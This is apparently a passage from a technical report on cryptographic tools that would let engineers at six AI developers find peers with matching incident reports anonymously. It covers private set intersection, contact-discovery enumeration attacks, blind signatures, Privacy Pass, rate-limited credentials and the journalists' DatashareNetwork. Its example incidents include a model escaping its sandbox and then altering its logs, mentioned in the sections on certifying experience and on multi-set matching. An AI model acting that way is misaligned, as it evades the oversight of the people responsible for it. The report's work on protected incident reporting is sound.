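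| Telegram | 20 accounts, 20 days | 100,000 | 908 | 5,000 in all, then 100 a day |

Hagen and colleagues could search only Signal completely, though it was the service most concerned with privacy. WhatsApp and Telegram kept users' address books on their servers, and Telegram used them to enforce a strict limit on new numbers. Signal kept no address books, so it couldn't distinguish a user who checked the same 500 friends every day from one who checked new strangers each time, and it had to set limits loose enough for people with many contacts. PSI has the same difficulty because, as Hagen and colleagues point out, its privacy makes it harder to detect that somebody has replaced most of their list since the last run.

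Their remedy, incremental contact discovery, relies on honest users' address books changing slowly. The server keeps the full register of users and a short list of recent changes. An honest user needs the full register only at the start and for new contacts, so the server can strictly limit queries to it and let everyone check the changes often. If 0.1% of the register changes each day, an attacker with one account finds about 32 users a day instead of 1,000. The server must store slightly more, and a client that stays offline too long must query the full register again.

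This remedy would not protect incident lists, even though they also change slowly. It works for phone numbers because one full query covers only a tiny fraction of possible numbers. With 400 labels, the one full query that every new member needs would cover them all.

Limits also fail when nobody enforces them. Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, told Hagen and colleagues that it had improved its detection of such attacks. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, tried the attack again between December 2024 and April 2025, using five accounts and one university server that they made no effort to disguise. They checked more than 100 million numbers an hour and confirmed 3.5 billion accounts, including some in China, Myanmar and North Korea, where WhatsApp was banned and having an account could be dangerous. The researchers confirmed that WhatsApp has since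 fixed the problem. If a service answered queries about labels at the same speed, an attacker could test the whole vocabulary in a few hundredths of a second.

### AirDrop: both sides have to know each other

AirDrop, Apple's service for sending files to nearby devices, has to solve a problem closer to the reporter's. When two strangers' devices meet, each should identify itself only if its owner is in the other's address book. *PrivateDrop* (Heinrich, Hollick and colleagues, 2021) found that AirDrop revealed too much during this check. A device looking for someone to send a file to gave hashes of its owner's phone numbers and email addresses to any device that offered to receive one. A receiving device gave out its own owner's hashes whenever it found the sender in its owner's address book. A manager whose number was in every employee's address book could therefore have collected the employees'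 private numbers and email addresses by starting AirDrop near them.

PrivateDrop replaces the exchange of hashes with two runs of PSI, based on a protocol by Jarecki and Liu. In the first run, the receiving device enters its owner's numbers and addresses, and the sending device enters its address book. The receiving device scrambles each of its entries with a fresh exponent. The sending device adds its own exponent, returns the results, and attaches a short proof that it used the same exponent every time. It also sends its scrambled address book. The receiving device removes its exponents, compares the results with the scrambled address book, and learns whether the address book contains its owner. The second run reverses the roles. Each device then reveals only an identifier that the other already has.

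Heinrich and colleagues suggest limits of 10 identifiers and 10,000 contacts per person, with padding up to those limits to hide the true numbers. Apple already verifies users' identifiers by text message or email, so it would sign the scrambled versions to stop people from claiming someone else's phone number. Address books need no signature, but the 10,000-contact limit restricts how many strangers' numbers a user can try in one run.

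The researchers tested the design on a MacBook Pro and an iPhone 12 mini, with 100 runs for each setting. Over a cable, with 10 identifiers and 1,000 contacts, the check took about twice as long as AirDrop's own. Even with 20 identifiers and 15,000 contacts, the check took less than half a second. Wireless connections added delays that varied, sometimes by about a second, because of how Apple's devices divide radio time. Preparing 10,000 contacts took 3.3 seconds, and a phone could do this while charging.

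That preparation also creates a privacy risk. If a device reuses its scrambled entries, anybody who meets it twice can recognise them and tell how many contacts its owner has added or removed. The researchers accepted some of this risk because AirDrop already sent a fixed account number that made users trackable. The risk would be serious for the reporter, since somebody could link the March report with the June one. An incident system would need fresh exponents for every run, which would take little computation with 400 labels.

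The repair performed well, but Apple did not adopt it. According to the project's website, PrivateDrop (2021), the researchers told Apple of the leak in May 2019 and gave it their solution in October 2020. By April 2021 Apple had not indicated that it was working on a fix.

### Signal's secure enclaves

Signal chose secure enclaves over PSI for contact discovery. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that runs a program in memory that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. A phone checks that statement, then encrypts its contacts so that only that program can read them. The program compares the contacts with Signal's list of users and sends back the matches.

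Scale was a good reason to look for an alternative to PSI. Hagen and colleagues estimate that with PSI, each WhatsApp user would first have to download about 8 gigabytes of scrambled data for a register of 2 billion people. In their experiments, phones running Signal queried both an old service that used hashes and a new one that used Intel's SGX enclave. The enclave protected contacts from Signal's staff but did nothing to stop guessing. The new service had the same query limits as the old one, and an attacker who used both could search twice as fast.

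Enclaves also lack a mathematical security proof like PSI's. Users have to trust the chip's maker, and Hagen and colleagues note that such hardware often has side channels, which leak information through timing or patterns of activity. If the program looks up each phone number at a different place in memory, an operator who can see which places it visits may be able to work out the numbers without reading the memory. The program can hide which entries it is looking up by reading the entire register for every batch of queries, which takes a lot of computation with billions of users but very little with a few hundred engineers.

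The original reason for using an enclave doesn't apply to six developers, though, because PSI on 400 labels moves kilobytes rather than gigabytes. An enclave's one remaining advantage is that the program inside can read the lists, so it could reject one that contained the whole vocabulary or had changed suspiciously since the previous week. The developers would have to decide whether that check is worth trusting a chip whose failures might stay hidden from them.

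### When only a number comes out

Even when a protocol reveals only the number of shared labels, an attacker can work out some of the labels by repeating the query with different lists. In three realistic scenarios in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022), such attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other side's set on average. In one scenario, based on COVID-19 contact tracing, the attacker found an average of 25.9 tokens of infected patients in 135 runs. This attack used the fact that some kinds of entry were more likely than others to be in the set, and it found 1.5 times as many tokens as an attack that ignored this. A dishonest peer could do the same with labels by starting with the failures that a particular developer's models were most likely to have.

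The method resembles a binary search. The peer enters all 400 labels and learns that the reporter has five of them. It then enters 200 of them. If the count is still five, none of the other 200 are on the reporter's list. If the count is two, the other half must contain three. The peer keeps dividing each group until the count is zero or equals the group's size, which means the reporter has none or all of the labels in that group.

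*AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2024) found that halving is inefficient when the attacker has few runs. In a version of its example adapted to labels, the reporter has three of eight labels, and the attacker knows that total and has one run left. If the attacker enters four labels, there is a 1 in 7 chance that the count will reveal every label in one of the two halves, for an expected gain of about 0.57 labels. If the attacker enters only two, the chance that both or neither are on the list is 13 in 28, and the expected gain rises to 0.93. A limit on runs therefore slows the attack less than a defender would calculate by assuming simple halving.

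Telling a peer only whether there is any match is a better defence, but it can still reveal the list. The peer can keep halving the vocabulary until one label remains, which takes at most nine more runs after the first match. Finding all five labels would take about 50 runs.

Some defences against these attacks would be ineffective or would damage the service. Requiring every list to contain at least ten entries would not help, because the peer could enter one real label and nine invented ones. Adding random noise to each count makes individual answers unreliable, but Jiang and colleagues designed a statistical version of their attack to work despite it. The noise would harm honest users more than attackers, because most pairs of engineers will share either one label or none, and noise large enough to hide that difference would also hide the match the reporter is looking for. According to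 Jiang and colleagues, Apple has a protocol that returns a count only above a threshold, which would suppress the same rare matches.

Developers might also want a combined list of every failure that anyone has seen. A private union protocol gives both parties all the items on either list and is supposed to hide who contributed which. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) shows how one party can use such a protocol to learn the other's list. The attacker splits the vocabulary in two and enters the first half. Any label from the second half that appears in the result must have come from the other party. A second run with the halves exchanged reveals the rest of that party's list. The attacker follows every rule, and requiring a minimum list length does not help. Raguso and colleagues conclude that rate limits and checks on inputs may be insufficient against such attackers.

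### What the limits would cost

Limiting the length of lists and the frequency of runs would still help with 400 labels. If each list may hold at most ten entries and each pair of members may run the protocol once a week, a dishonest peer needs 40 runs, and so 40 weeks, to test every label. Ten members who share their results can test them all in four weeks. An honest engineer who has seen fifteen kinds of failure must leave out five each week, so a real match may come a week late.

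It also matters whether the limit covers all of a participant's runs or only those with the same counterpart. Suppose 300 engineers take part, 50 at each developer. A reporter who wants to compare lists with everyone at the other five developers needs 250 runs, which would take almost five years at one run a week in total. If the limit is one run a week for each pair, the reporter can finish in an afternoon, but each participant must then be able to recognise a returning counterpart, which unlinkability is supposed to prevent.

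Guessing would be infeasible if identifiers came from a large enough set of possible values. Hagen and colleagues suggest letting users replace phone numbers with random or self-chosen names that are hard to guess. Engineers could similarly match incident reports on the exact fingerprint of a malicious file or the full text of an error message. This would work for two developers who had encountered the same software, but it would miss the peers the reporter most wants to find, those who have seen the same behaviour in a different model, because their records would not match exactly.

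Certified inputs, which PrivateDrop uses for phone numbers, would stop people from claiming labels at will, but somebody would have to certify that an engineer had seen a sandbox escape. The employer is the obvious candidate, but it would then have a signed record of which employee knew about which failure. An independent issuer could more easily certify membership and a fixed number of protocol runs, provided it could count a member's runs without learning who the member was.

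## Anonymous credentials: proving membership without a name, from Privacy Pass to identity wallets

Anonymous credentials make it possible to count a member's protocol runs without learning who the member is, which private matching could not do. They can also prove that a message comes from an engineer at one of the six developers. The cryptography behind them is old and strong. The difficulties come from who runs the issuer, how many people enrol, and what the issuer can certify.

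### Signing without seeing

The simplest anonymous credential is a blind signature, a signature on a message that the signer cannot see. *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) proposed blind signatures so that a bank could sign electronic coins without being able to trace who spent them. Chaum later built them on RSA, a signature system in which a public exponent and the signer's secret exponent cancel each other. For example, if the public exponent is 3 and the secret exponent is 7, raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7, modulo 33, gives back the original number.

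1. The holder wants a signature on the message 5 and picks a secret blinding factor, 2. The holder computes 2³ = 8 and sends the signer 5 × 8 = 40, which is 7 modulo 33.
2. The signer raises 7 to the power 7 and returns the result, 28.
3. The holder divides 28 by 2 and gets 14, the signature.
4. Anyone can check it with the public exponent, because 14³ = 2,744, which is 5 modulo 33.

The signer's secret exponent signs the 5 and also turns the 8 back into a 2, which the holder can then remove. The signer has seen only 7 and 28. Those numbers fit the message 5 with the blinding factor 2, but they fit the message 10 with the factor 16 equally well, since 10 × 16³ is also 7 modulo 33. Every other usable message has a factor that fits too, so the signer cannot work out which message it signed, however much computing power it has. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, points out that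 this secrecy would survive a quantum computer, although someone with such a computer could forge new signatures. For somebody who reports an incident in 2026, this is better than the reverse, because a signature forged in 2035 would not expose the old report.

Real systems sign a hash of the message because bare RSA signatures can be multiplied together to forge new ones. The signatures on 5 and 10 are 14 and 10, and their product, 8 modulo 33, is a valid signature on 17, which nobody signed. *The Power of RSA Inversion Oracles* (Bellare, Namprempre and colleagues, 2001) analyses Chaum's scheme with an idealised hash function. The proof assumes that someone who has obtained a certain number of signatures cannot compute one more. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood) specifies a version for use on the internet.

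### Privacy Pass

Websites use blind signatures mainly to tell people from bots. Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare researchers helped write, lets someone pass a check once and then show tokens instead of solving puzzles at every site. Apple, Google and the Brave browser run versions of it. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) that billions of people probably use it every day, mostly without knowing.

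The user's software picks a long random serial number and gets a blind signature on it. To use the token, the software sends the number and the signature to the website. The website verifies the signature, checks that the number isn't in a database of used numbers, and then adds it. Each token works once and reveals almost nothing except that its holder passed the check.

*The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) separates the party that checks a person from the party that signs tokens. For the six developers, a personnel department could confirm that someone is an engineer, an independent issuer could sign the tokens, and peers could check them. The design is meant to prevent anyone from linking a token's use to its issuance, even if all these parties pool their records.

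Timing can defeat this guarantee. If an engineer requests a token at 14:01 and a report arrives with one at 14:02, the issuer and the operator can link the two by comparing timestamps. Green considers this difficult at Cloudflare, which handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a second, but it would be trivial on a service that carries three reports a month. The remedy is for every member's software to fetch a batch of tokens on the same day each month, whether or not the member has anything to report.

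Privacy Pass also has a faster token based on an OPRF instead of RSA. Checking it requires the issuer's secret key, so any peer able to check these tokens could also forge them. Six rival developers would do better with RSA tokens, which anyone can check with a public key. A search network for journalists also uses one-time tokens to limit its members' queries.

### Credentials that can be shown again

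A reusable credential can hold several facts, and its holder chooses which to reveal, a feature cryptographers call selective disclosure. An engineer could prove that they work at one of the six developers without revealing which one. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical system in 2001. Many newer designs use BBS signatures, named after a 2004 scheme by Boneh, Boyen and Shacham.

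Both rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that they know the exponent in 5⁷ = 17, modulo 23, without giving away the 7. They pick a random number, 6, and send 5⁶ = 8. The checker replies with a random challenge, 2. The engineer answers with 6 + 2 × 7 = 20, and the checker confirms that 5²⁰ and 8 × 17² are both 12. The random 6 masks the 7 in the answer. A cheat can prepare for one challenge, but has almost no chance of guessing the right one if the group of numbers is large. Anyone can produce a matching record without the secret by picking the challenge and answer first and then computing the opening number, so a record of the exchange reveals nothing about the secret.

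In BBS, the issuer encodes the facts as numbers m₁, m₂ and so on, and combines them with public group elements into one value, B = g × h₁^m₁ × h₂^m₂ × …. The issuer then picks a random number c and uses a secret key x to compute A = B^(1/(x+c)). The pair (A, c) is the signature. Showing A twice would let anyone link the two occasions, so the holder picks a new random r each time and sends A^r and B^r × A^(−rc). The second value equals the first raised to the power x, which a peer can confirm using the issuer's public key and a pairing, an operation that compares hidden exponents. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the holder built the second value from a real list of facts, while revealing only some of them.

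BBS is not yet an internet standard. A cryptography group still had it on the agenda for its July meeting at the IETF, the internet's main standards body (IETF, 2026).

### Counting without recognising

A credential with no usage limit would let a dishonest peer run private matching as often as it wanted. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), which can be shown a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the showings.

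Each time a holder shows the credential, their software sends a tag. To compute it, the software hashes a description of the context, such as "mailbox 117, week 49", and raises the result to the power 1/(k+i), where k is a secret in the credential and i is a counter. A zero-knowledge proof shows that i is below the limit without revealing i. If a holder uses the same i twice in one context, the two tags are identical and the peer refuses the second. Tags made with a different i or in a different context look unrelated.

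This resolves the conflict over limits on matching. If the limit is one, a member who returns to mailbox 117 within week 49 must repeat the earlier tag, but gets a new one at mailbox 118 or in week 50. The tag is then a pseudonym valid only within one context. *IETF 123 privacy pass notes* (Trouton, 2025) records that ARC's designers did not intend it to produce pseudonyms, but raises the reuse of a counter value as an exception.

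The IETF's working group gave up on ARC on 22 July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version whose unlinkability would withstand quantum computers, according to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). Patton explains that a quantum computer could recover k+i from a stored tag, and that two tags whose values differ by less than the limit probably came from the same person. An eavesdropper could therefore save tags now and link an engineer's reports years later.

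Patton describes a repair in which the holder computes tags from a random polynomial instead. If the holder stays within the limit, the tags reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, but the work grows in proportion to the limit. An engineer who may contact each of 250 peers once a week would need a limit of 1,000 for a four-week credential. The repair still lacks a full security analysis.

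Attention has moved to Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT). Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, designed ACT so that a holder can spend from a balance without the issuer being able to link the transactions. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* lists Cloudflare and Google as exploring ACT to limit requests by AI agents. In a related project, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are building anonymous tokens to prove that a visitor is a human or an authorised bot, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

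| Scheme | Showings | Who can check it | What a future quantum computer could do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA token | One | Anyone with the public key | Forge tokens, but not link old ones | In use in Privacy Pass |
| OPRF token | One | Holders of the issuer's secret key | Forge tokens, but not link old ones | In use in Privacy Pass |
| BBS credential | Unlimited | Anyone with the public key | Forge credentials, but not link old showings | Not yet an internet standard |
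| ARC | A fixed number | Holders of the issuer's secret key | Forge credentials and link old showings | Abandoned by its working group |
| ACT | Until the credits run out | The issuer | Forge credits, but not link old payments | Draft |

### Europe's identity wallet

The European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app for documents such as driving licences, shows how hard these tools are to introduce even where the law favours them. The regulation "literally mandates unlinkability", according to a University of Münster article, but the technical plan relies on ordinary signatures.

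Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025) explains that two businesses that store the signatures and public keys they receive can compare them and recognise the same customer. The plan's main remedies were short-lived documents, which its text describes as only a partial solution, and rules and enforcement to deter collusion. Using a fresh copy of the document each time would stop two businesses from matching their records, but the issuer, who signed every copy, could still recognise each one.

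Lehmann, in *Innovation Highlights of EUDI Funke*, states that practical alternatives have existed since 2001 and that the wallet's planners passed them over because they lacked device binding, which ensures that a credential works only on its owner's phone. Partisia's *A cryptographer's feedback on the European digital identity framework* explains that the secure chips in phones can make ordinary signatures but cannot compute BBS-style proofs, so the credential would have to be stored where its owner could copy it and share it with friends. The planners had a legitimate concern about fraud by holders, but their decision weakened privacy for everyone.

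Researchers have more recently tried to satisfy both sides. The phone's chip signs as it does now, and the app proves in zero knowledge that it has valid signatures from the government and the chip, without showing either. Governments would not have to change how they sign documents. In *SoK*, Bormann and Lehmann (2026) treat this as one of two main routes, along with dedicated signatures such as BBS. The University of Münster considered it highly unlikely that the first wallets would include such proofs.

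Member states had until 24 December 2026 to provide the wallets, but a Latvian official told reporters that practically no country would meet the deadline, as Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports. Certification requirements were still unfinished. Digital rights groups had warned in September that the privacy safeguards were not ready either, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). Six AI developers could move faster because they have no existing cards to support and no list of approved algorithms to wait for, but they would have the same trouble with copying on phones and laptops.

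### How an issuer can defeat its own credentials

Blind signing hides the message from the signer, but the signer can still choose which key to use. An issuer that signs each engineer's tokens with a different key can identify who wrote a report by checking which key verifies its token. Hidden marks in the tokens could also identify the writer, and nine bits are enough to give each of 300 engineers a different number. Davidson and colleagues recommend a consistency check to ensure that everyone receives the same key. Each of the six developers could publish a copy of the issuer's key, and a member's software could fetch all six anonymously and stop if any differed. The issuer should also change its key only on fixed dates, because a key used for only one afternoon would reveal that the report came from someone who enrolled that afternoon.

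Developers can easily make a less malicious version of this mistake. If each developer certifies its own staff with its own key, each token reveals the reporter's employer and narrows the possible reporters from 300 to 50. The developers need a common issuer, or a way to prove that one of their six keys was used to sign the credential without revealing which one.

Low enrolment does similar damage even if nobody cheats. If only 12 engineers sign up and two of them work at the reporter's company, an employer who suspects that a report came from inside has only two people to question. Signing up may also make an engineer look as if they intend to complain. The developers could enrol all eligible engineers automatically and keep the service closed until each company has a minimum number of members.

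### Lending and revocation

Anonymity also protects people who misuse credentials. Green warns that thieves can copy a stolen credential many times without anyone noticing, because nothing ties it to a person. An engineer might also lend one to a manager who wants to see what rivals are reporting. Rate limits help because all the copies share one allowance and a repeated tag exposes the overuse. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 system deters lending by making anyone who lends one credential hand over the secret behind all their others. Chips that could compute the proofs would prevent copying, but none of these measures would stop an engineer from logging in and letting the manager read the screen.

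The issuer eventually has to withdraw a credential because its holder has resigned or abused the service. An ordinary blocklist identifies credentials by serial number, but a fixed serial number would link all of a member's messages. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), on identifying bots, accepts this limitation and rules out allow lists, deny lists and audits of behaviour.

A small group has better ways to revoke access. All credentials can expire on the same day each month, and the issuer can decline to renew those of people who have left. Someone who resigns the day after renewal then keeps access for about four weeks. Removal is faster if members must prove in zero knowledge that the hidden serial number in their credential is not on a public list of withdrawn ones. With ACT, the issuer normally refunds a token after use, and it can refuse the refund to cut off an abuser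 without learning who it was.

A dishonest issuer could also use revocation to find the reporter. It could suspend half of the 300 members, check whether the reporter's next message still carried a valid credential, and keep halving the group, as in the attacks on private matching, until one name was left after at most nine rounds. The defence is to publish all withdrawals in a list that is identical for everyone, change it only on fixed dates, and require several developers to approve each change. Members would then notice if 150 of them were suspended at once.

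### Who can certify experience

An employer can fairly easily certify membership because it already knows who works for it. Certifying that an engineer has relevant experience with a particular failure is much harder because, as with certified lists for private matching, the employer would have to record who knows what. A blind signature does not help, because the employer cannot check an experience label it cannot see, and labels that engineers choose for themselves do not prove experience.

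An independent examiner could interview the engineer and look at evidence, much as NASA's analysts telephone pilots. But the examiner would then know both the person and the failure, and a court could seek that information from the examiner too. A simpler compromise is to certify only what the employer already knows, such as "has worked on cyber tests." That credential excludes most people who have no reason to ask about sandbox escapes. The peer can test the rest by asking what the model did after it escaped.

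Several cryptographic protocols combine certification with matching, so that a party can match on a label only if someone has certified them for it. Balfanz and colleagues introduced one, called secret handshakes, in 2003, with the example of an intelligence agent who will identify herself only to another agent. For each label, an authority holds a secret exponent s. It gives a member with the pseudonym P the value H(P)^s, where H is a hash function whose outputs are group elements. Two members exchange pseudonyms, and each uses a pairing to compute a key from their own secret value and the other's pseudonym. The keys match if the authority certified both members for the same label. Otherwise the keys differ, and neither member learns the other's label.

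Members need a new pseudonym for every handshake, since a repeated one would link their conversations. The authority that issues the pseudonyms knows who received each one, so it can identify both parties from a recording of the handshake. Secret handshakes therefore protect the reporter from the wrong peer but do not reduce the risk from the authority.

De Cristofaro and Tsudik's authorised PSI (2010) suits the lists of labels more directly. An authority signs each label that a participant may ask about, and the protocol returns a match only for signed labels. With the toy RSA key, suppose "sandbox escape in a cyber test" hashes to 5 and the reporter's signature for it is 14. The peer has the same label, picks the secret exponent 2 and publishes 5² = 25. The reporter sends the 14 (in practice, under a disguise that they can remove afterwards). The peer raises it to the power 3 × 2 = 6 and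 returns 25, which matches the published value. A reporter with no signature who sent the bare 5 would get back 5⁶ = 16, which does not match.

The peer never finds out whether the reporter had a signature. Requiring signatures stops a dishonest reporter from testing all 400 labels, which ordinary PSI allows. But the peer's own list is unsigned, so a peer could enter all 400 labels and appear to have seen everything. Certifying both lists requires a second run with the roles reversed.

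Both constructions need the two engineers to be online together. Matchmaking encryption, which Ateniese and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets a sender leave a message for a stranger to open later. Each side sets conditions the other must meet, and the receiver can decrypt the message only if both sets are met. If decryption fails, the receiver learns that there was no match, but not whose conditions were unmet. A reporter could post one encrypted message that only engineers certified for "sandbox escape in a cyber test" could open, and those engineers could ignore anything from uncertified senders. Ateniese and colleagues used a simpler version, which matches identities, to build a bulletin board on Tor, an anonymity network. Their general version depends on much heavier cryptography. In the simpler version, whoever holds the authority's master key can open every message, so the six developers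 would have to split that key among themselves.

### Doing without an issuer

Ring signatures need no issuer. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman published the idea in 2001 as a way for an insider to leak a secret credibly. The signer collects the public keys of a group, including their own, and produces a signature that any member could have made. In simplified form, the message determines a total, and each public key turns a number into a share of it. The signer picks random numbers for everyone else, calculates the missing share, and uses their own secret key to find a number that produces it. A checker can confirm that the shares add up to the total but cannot tell whose secret key was used. The other members don't have to agree to this or know that their keys were included.

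The reporter therefore does not depend on an issuer, who could hand out marked keys, refuse enrolment or keep a list of applicants. A signature on behalf of 300 engineers would take roughly 80 kilobytes in the original scheme, which is acceptable for a few reports a month. But someone has to publish a directory of each engineer's key, and the employers are again the obvious source. An employer that listed a false key under an employee's name could sign as a member itself. The reporter must also use the full directory every time. Otherwise, an observer who guessed that the March and June reports had the same author could look for engineers who were in both signing groups.

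Basic ring signatures also don't reveal when the same member signs more than once, so one member could flood the service with reports and nobody could tell that they came from a single person. Later versions add a tag that repeats when the same member signs twice in one context, which lets the service limit reports per member again. Even these signatures certify only that the signer's key is in the directory, not that the signer has witnessed an incident such as a model leaving its sandbox.

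## The journalists' search network: matching, credentials and messaging in one system

The reporter needs a system that combines private matching, anonymous credentials and messaging. DatashareNetwork is the closest anyone has come to building one. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, designed it with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which published the Panama Papers on offshore companies. A journalist can use it to ask whether any colleague holds documents that mention certain names, and then to talk to that colleague without either learning who the other is. If it searched incident records for incident labels instead of documents for names, it would do most of what the reporter at one of the six AI developers wants.

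ICIJ already had a central search tool, Datashare, for leaks in its own possession. More than 600 journalists used it to work together on the 12 million documents of the Pandora Papers, according to Saraga (2022), in *C4DT Focus N°2*. But members also collect documents of their own, which colleagues elsewhere cannot search. Carmela Troncoso, who heads the EPFL laboratory, told Saraga that a journalist working on companies in one country may ignore the foreign businesses in the same files, even though somebody abroad may be looking for them. Putting everyone's files in one place would solve this, but EPFL's *A secure, decentralized search engine for journalists* (2020) explains that it would create too conspicuous a target for hackers.

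### What the journalists asked for

ICIJ has about 250 permanent members in 84 countries. It surveyed 70 of them, and its data team then met weekly with DatashareNetwork's designers for more than a year. Lueks and colleagues report that 64% of those surveyed would prefer to remain anonymous in some cases, and that 60% wanted a screening conversation before deciding whether to share a document. DatashareNetwork therefore separates searching from sharing. It finds a match and opens a conversation, and if the two journalists decide to exchange documents, they do so by some other means.

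Only 38% of the journalists had a computer that was always online, and half had a fast connection. But 21% would wait hours for search results, and another 56% would wait a day or more. If a message can take a day to arrive, a protocol that needs ten rounds can take weeks, so the designers limited themselves to one question and one answer. They also rejected private information retrieval, a method of fetching a database entry without revealing which one, because it needs a fixed list of searchable terms. Nobody could have put Mossack Fonseca, the law firm in the Panama Papers, on such a list in advance. The six developers would have a fixed list of 400 labels, which gives them more methods to choose from.

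The researchers concluded that the journalists should treat one another as a threat, which they had not done at first, because a government or a criminal group could bribe, hack or threaten a member and run searches from that person's account. ICIJ asked for a design that did not rely on it to protect anyone's privacy, so that nobody would gain by putting pressure on it. NASA, by contrast, learns each pilot's name and promises to discard it. ICIJ is both issuer and operator, since it decides who is a member and runs the server, and the design has to protect members even if ICIJ combines what it sees in the two roles.

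### One search from start to finish

Suppose a journalist in Chicago wants to find documents that mention both a certain shipping company and a certain bank.

1. At the start of the month, her software logs in to ICIJ and collects a limited number of one-time tokens. Each is a blind signature on a fresh public key, so ICIJ cannot recognise it later.
2. Other members have already made their documents searchable. Each owner's software picks out the people, organisations and places named in every document, scrambles the names under a secret key and compresses the results into an index. It posts the index on a bulletin board that all members can read, under a pseudonym, with a contact key and the number of documents.
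3. The searcher's software disguises the two names with a fresh secret exponent and adds eight random entries, since every query has ten. It posts the query on the bulletin board with a token and a fresh key for replies.
4. Each owner's software checks that the token is valid and unused. It raises the ten numbers to the owner's own secret exponent and leaves the result in a one-time mailbox on the server.
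5. The searcher's software collects the replies, removes its own exponent and compares what is left with each owner's index. It finds that one pseudonym has a document containing both names.
6. The searcher writes to that pseudonym, again through one-time mailboxes. The owner can question her, refuse or ignore her. If they agree to cooperate, they move to encrypted email or a messaging app.

All the traffic goes through Tor, by a new route for each request, to hide the members' network addresses from the server.

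To agree on a mailbox, each member's program applies its own secret exponent to the other's public key, and both get the same number, as in the earlier toy example. Each program then hashes that number together with the sender's public key and a count of earlier messages to get the mailbox's address. A second hash gives the encryption key. The address looks random to the server, and each message goes to a different address. The server deletes messages after seven days.

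In step 4, every owner replies to every query, and the owner's software cannot detect whether anything matched, so the replies do not reveal the outcome of a search. A conversation would reveal a match, because two members have a reason to write to each other only after one. The designers therefore hide conversations by other means.

### A thousand documents in one exchange

Ordinary private set intersection compares two lists. The searcher has to compare one query with 1,000 lists, one for each of an owner's documents, because both names must appear in the same document. The owner could run the protocol 1,000 times with a different secret each time, but this would be slow. Using one secret for all the documents is faster but reveals too much.

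Suppose the shipping company's name hashes to 4, the bank's to 13 and a politician's to 9. The owner's secret exponent is 7, and the arithmetic is modulo 23 as before. Document 1 names the company and the bank, whose hashes become 8 and 9. Document 2 names the company and the politician, whose hashes become 8 and 4. If the owner published these numbers, anybody could see the 8 twice and know that the two documents shared a name, without making a query. Over a large collection, anybody could use such repetitions to tell which documents were related and how often the most common names occurred.

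In multi-set private set intersection (MS-PSI), which Lueks and colleagues devised for this purpose, the owner also hashes each scrambled name together with its document's number before publishing. The index then contains the hashes of "1, 8", "1, 9", "2, 8" and "2, 4", which have no visible connection. The searcher goes through the usual exchange once and gets 8 for the company and 9 for the bank, without learning the 7. Her software computes the hashes of "1, 8", "1, 9", "2, 8" and "2, 9" and finds all but the last in the index. Document 1 therefore matches her full query, while document 2 contains only the company. Hashing is about a hundred times faster than exponentiation, so trying every document number takes little time.

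Lueks and colleagues estimated the cost of a search for 10 keywords in 1,000 documents with 100 keywords each:

| Method | Searcher's computing time | Owner's computing time | Traffic per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain protocol, fresh secret each time | 2 s | 11 s | 3.84 MB |
| One run per document, index sent in advance | 2 s | 1 s | 640 KB |
| MS-PSI, index sent in advance | 12 ms | 1 ms | 640 bytes |

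The 640 bytes are ten 32-byte numbers sent in each direction. This doesn't include the index, which is about 400 KB per owner after compression. A member who wants to search 999 colleagues has to first download about 400 MB of indexes, so part of the saving comes from transferring data before the search.

On an ordinary desktop processor, a prototype took 14 seconds to prepare an index and about 27 seconds to process all the replies from 999 owners. Even if 1,000 journalists each made ten queries a day, answering them would take an owner's computer less than 20 seconds a day.

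Engineers could use the same method by treating each incident as a document. An engineer whose model left its sandbox and then altered its logs could search for peers who had seen both behaviors in one incident, excluding those who had seen them only in separate incidents.

The searcher, however, learns more than she asked for. In a worked example on their conference slides, Lueks and colleagues search three documents for the words "Mickey" and "mouse". The protocol reveals that one document has both words, one has neither and one has only "Mickey", although the searcher needed to know only about the first. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2022) describes a version designed to prevent this. The searcher encrypts the query so that the owner's software can compute on it without reading it. The software checks each document for a match, combines the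 results and returns one encrypted answer, which shows only whether the collection has any match.

Searching 1,000 documents this way took 54 seconds, while MS-PSI took less than one second. A version that returned the number of matching documents took 8.7 seconds. If 1,000 journalists each searched once a day, giving each a one-bit answer would occupy one core of each owner's processor for nearly 15 hours a day. An engineer with a dozen incident records should need much less processor time, so six AI developers could probably use the slower search and keep the privacy that the journalists' network gave up.

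### Forty queries for everyone's labels

A dishonest member can still learn other people's lists by sending enough queries. Lueks and colleagues show that an attacker interested in *n* keywords needs at least *n*/*lim* queries, where *lim* is the largest number of keywords allowed in one query, because each keyword has to appear in at least one query. That number is also enough, because the answers show which keywords are in which documents. DatashareNetwork sets *lim* at 10, so somebody with a list of a million names would need 100,000 queries, far more than any member's tokens would allow.

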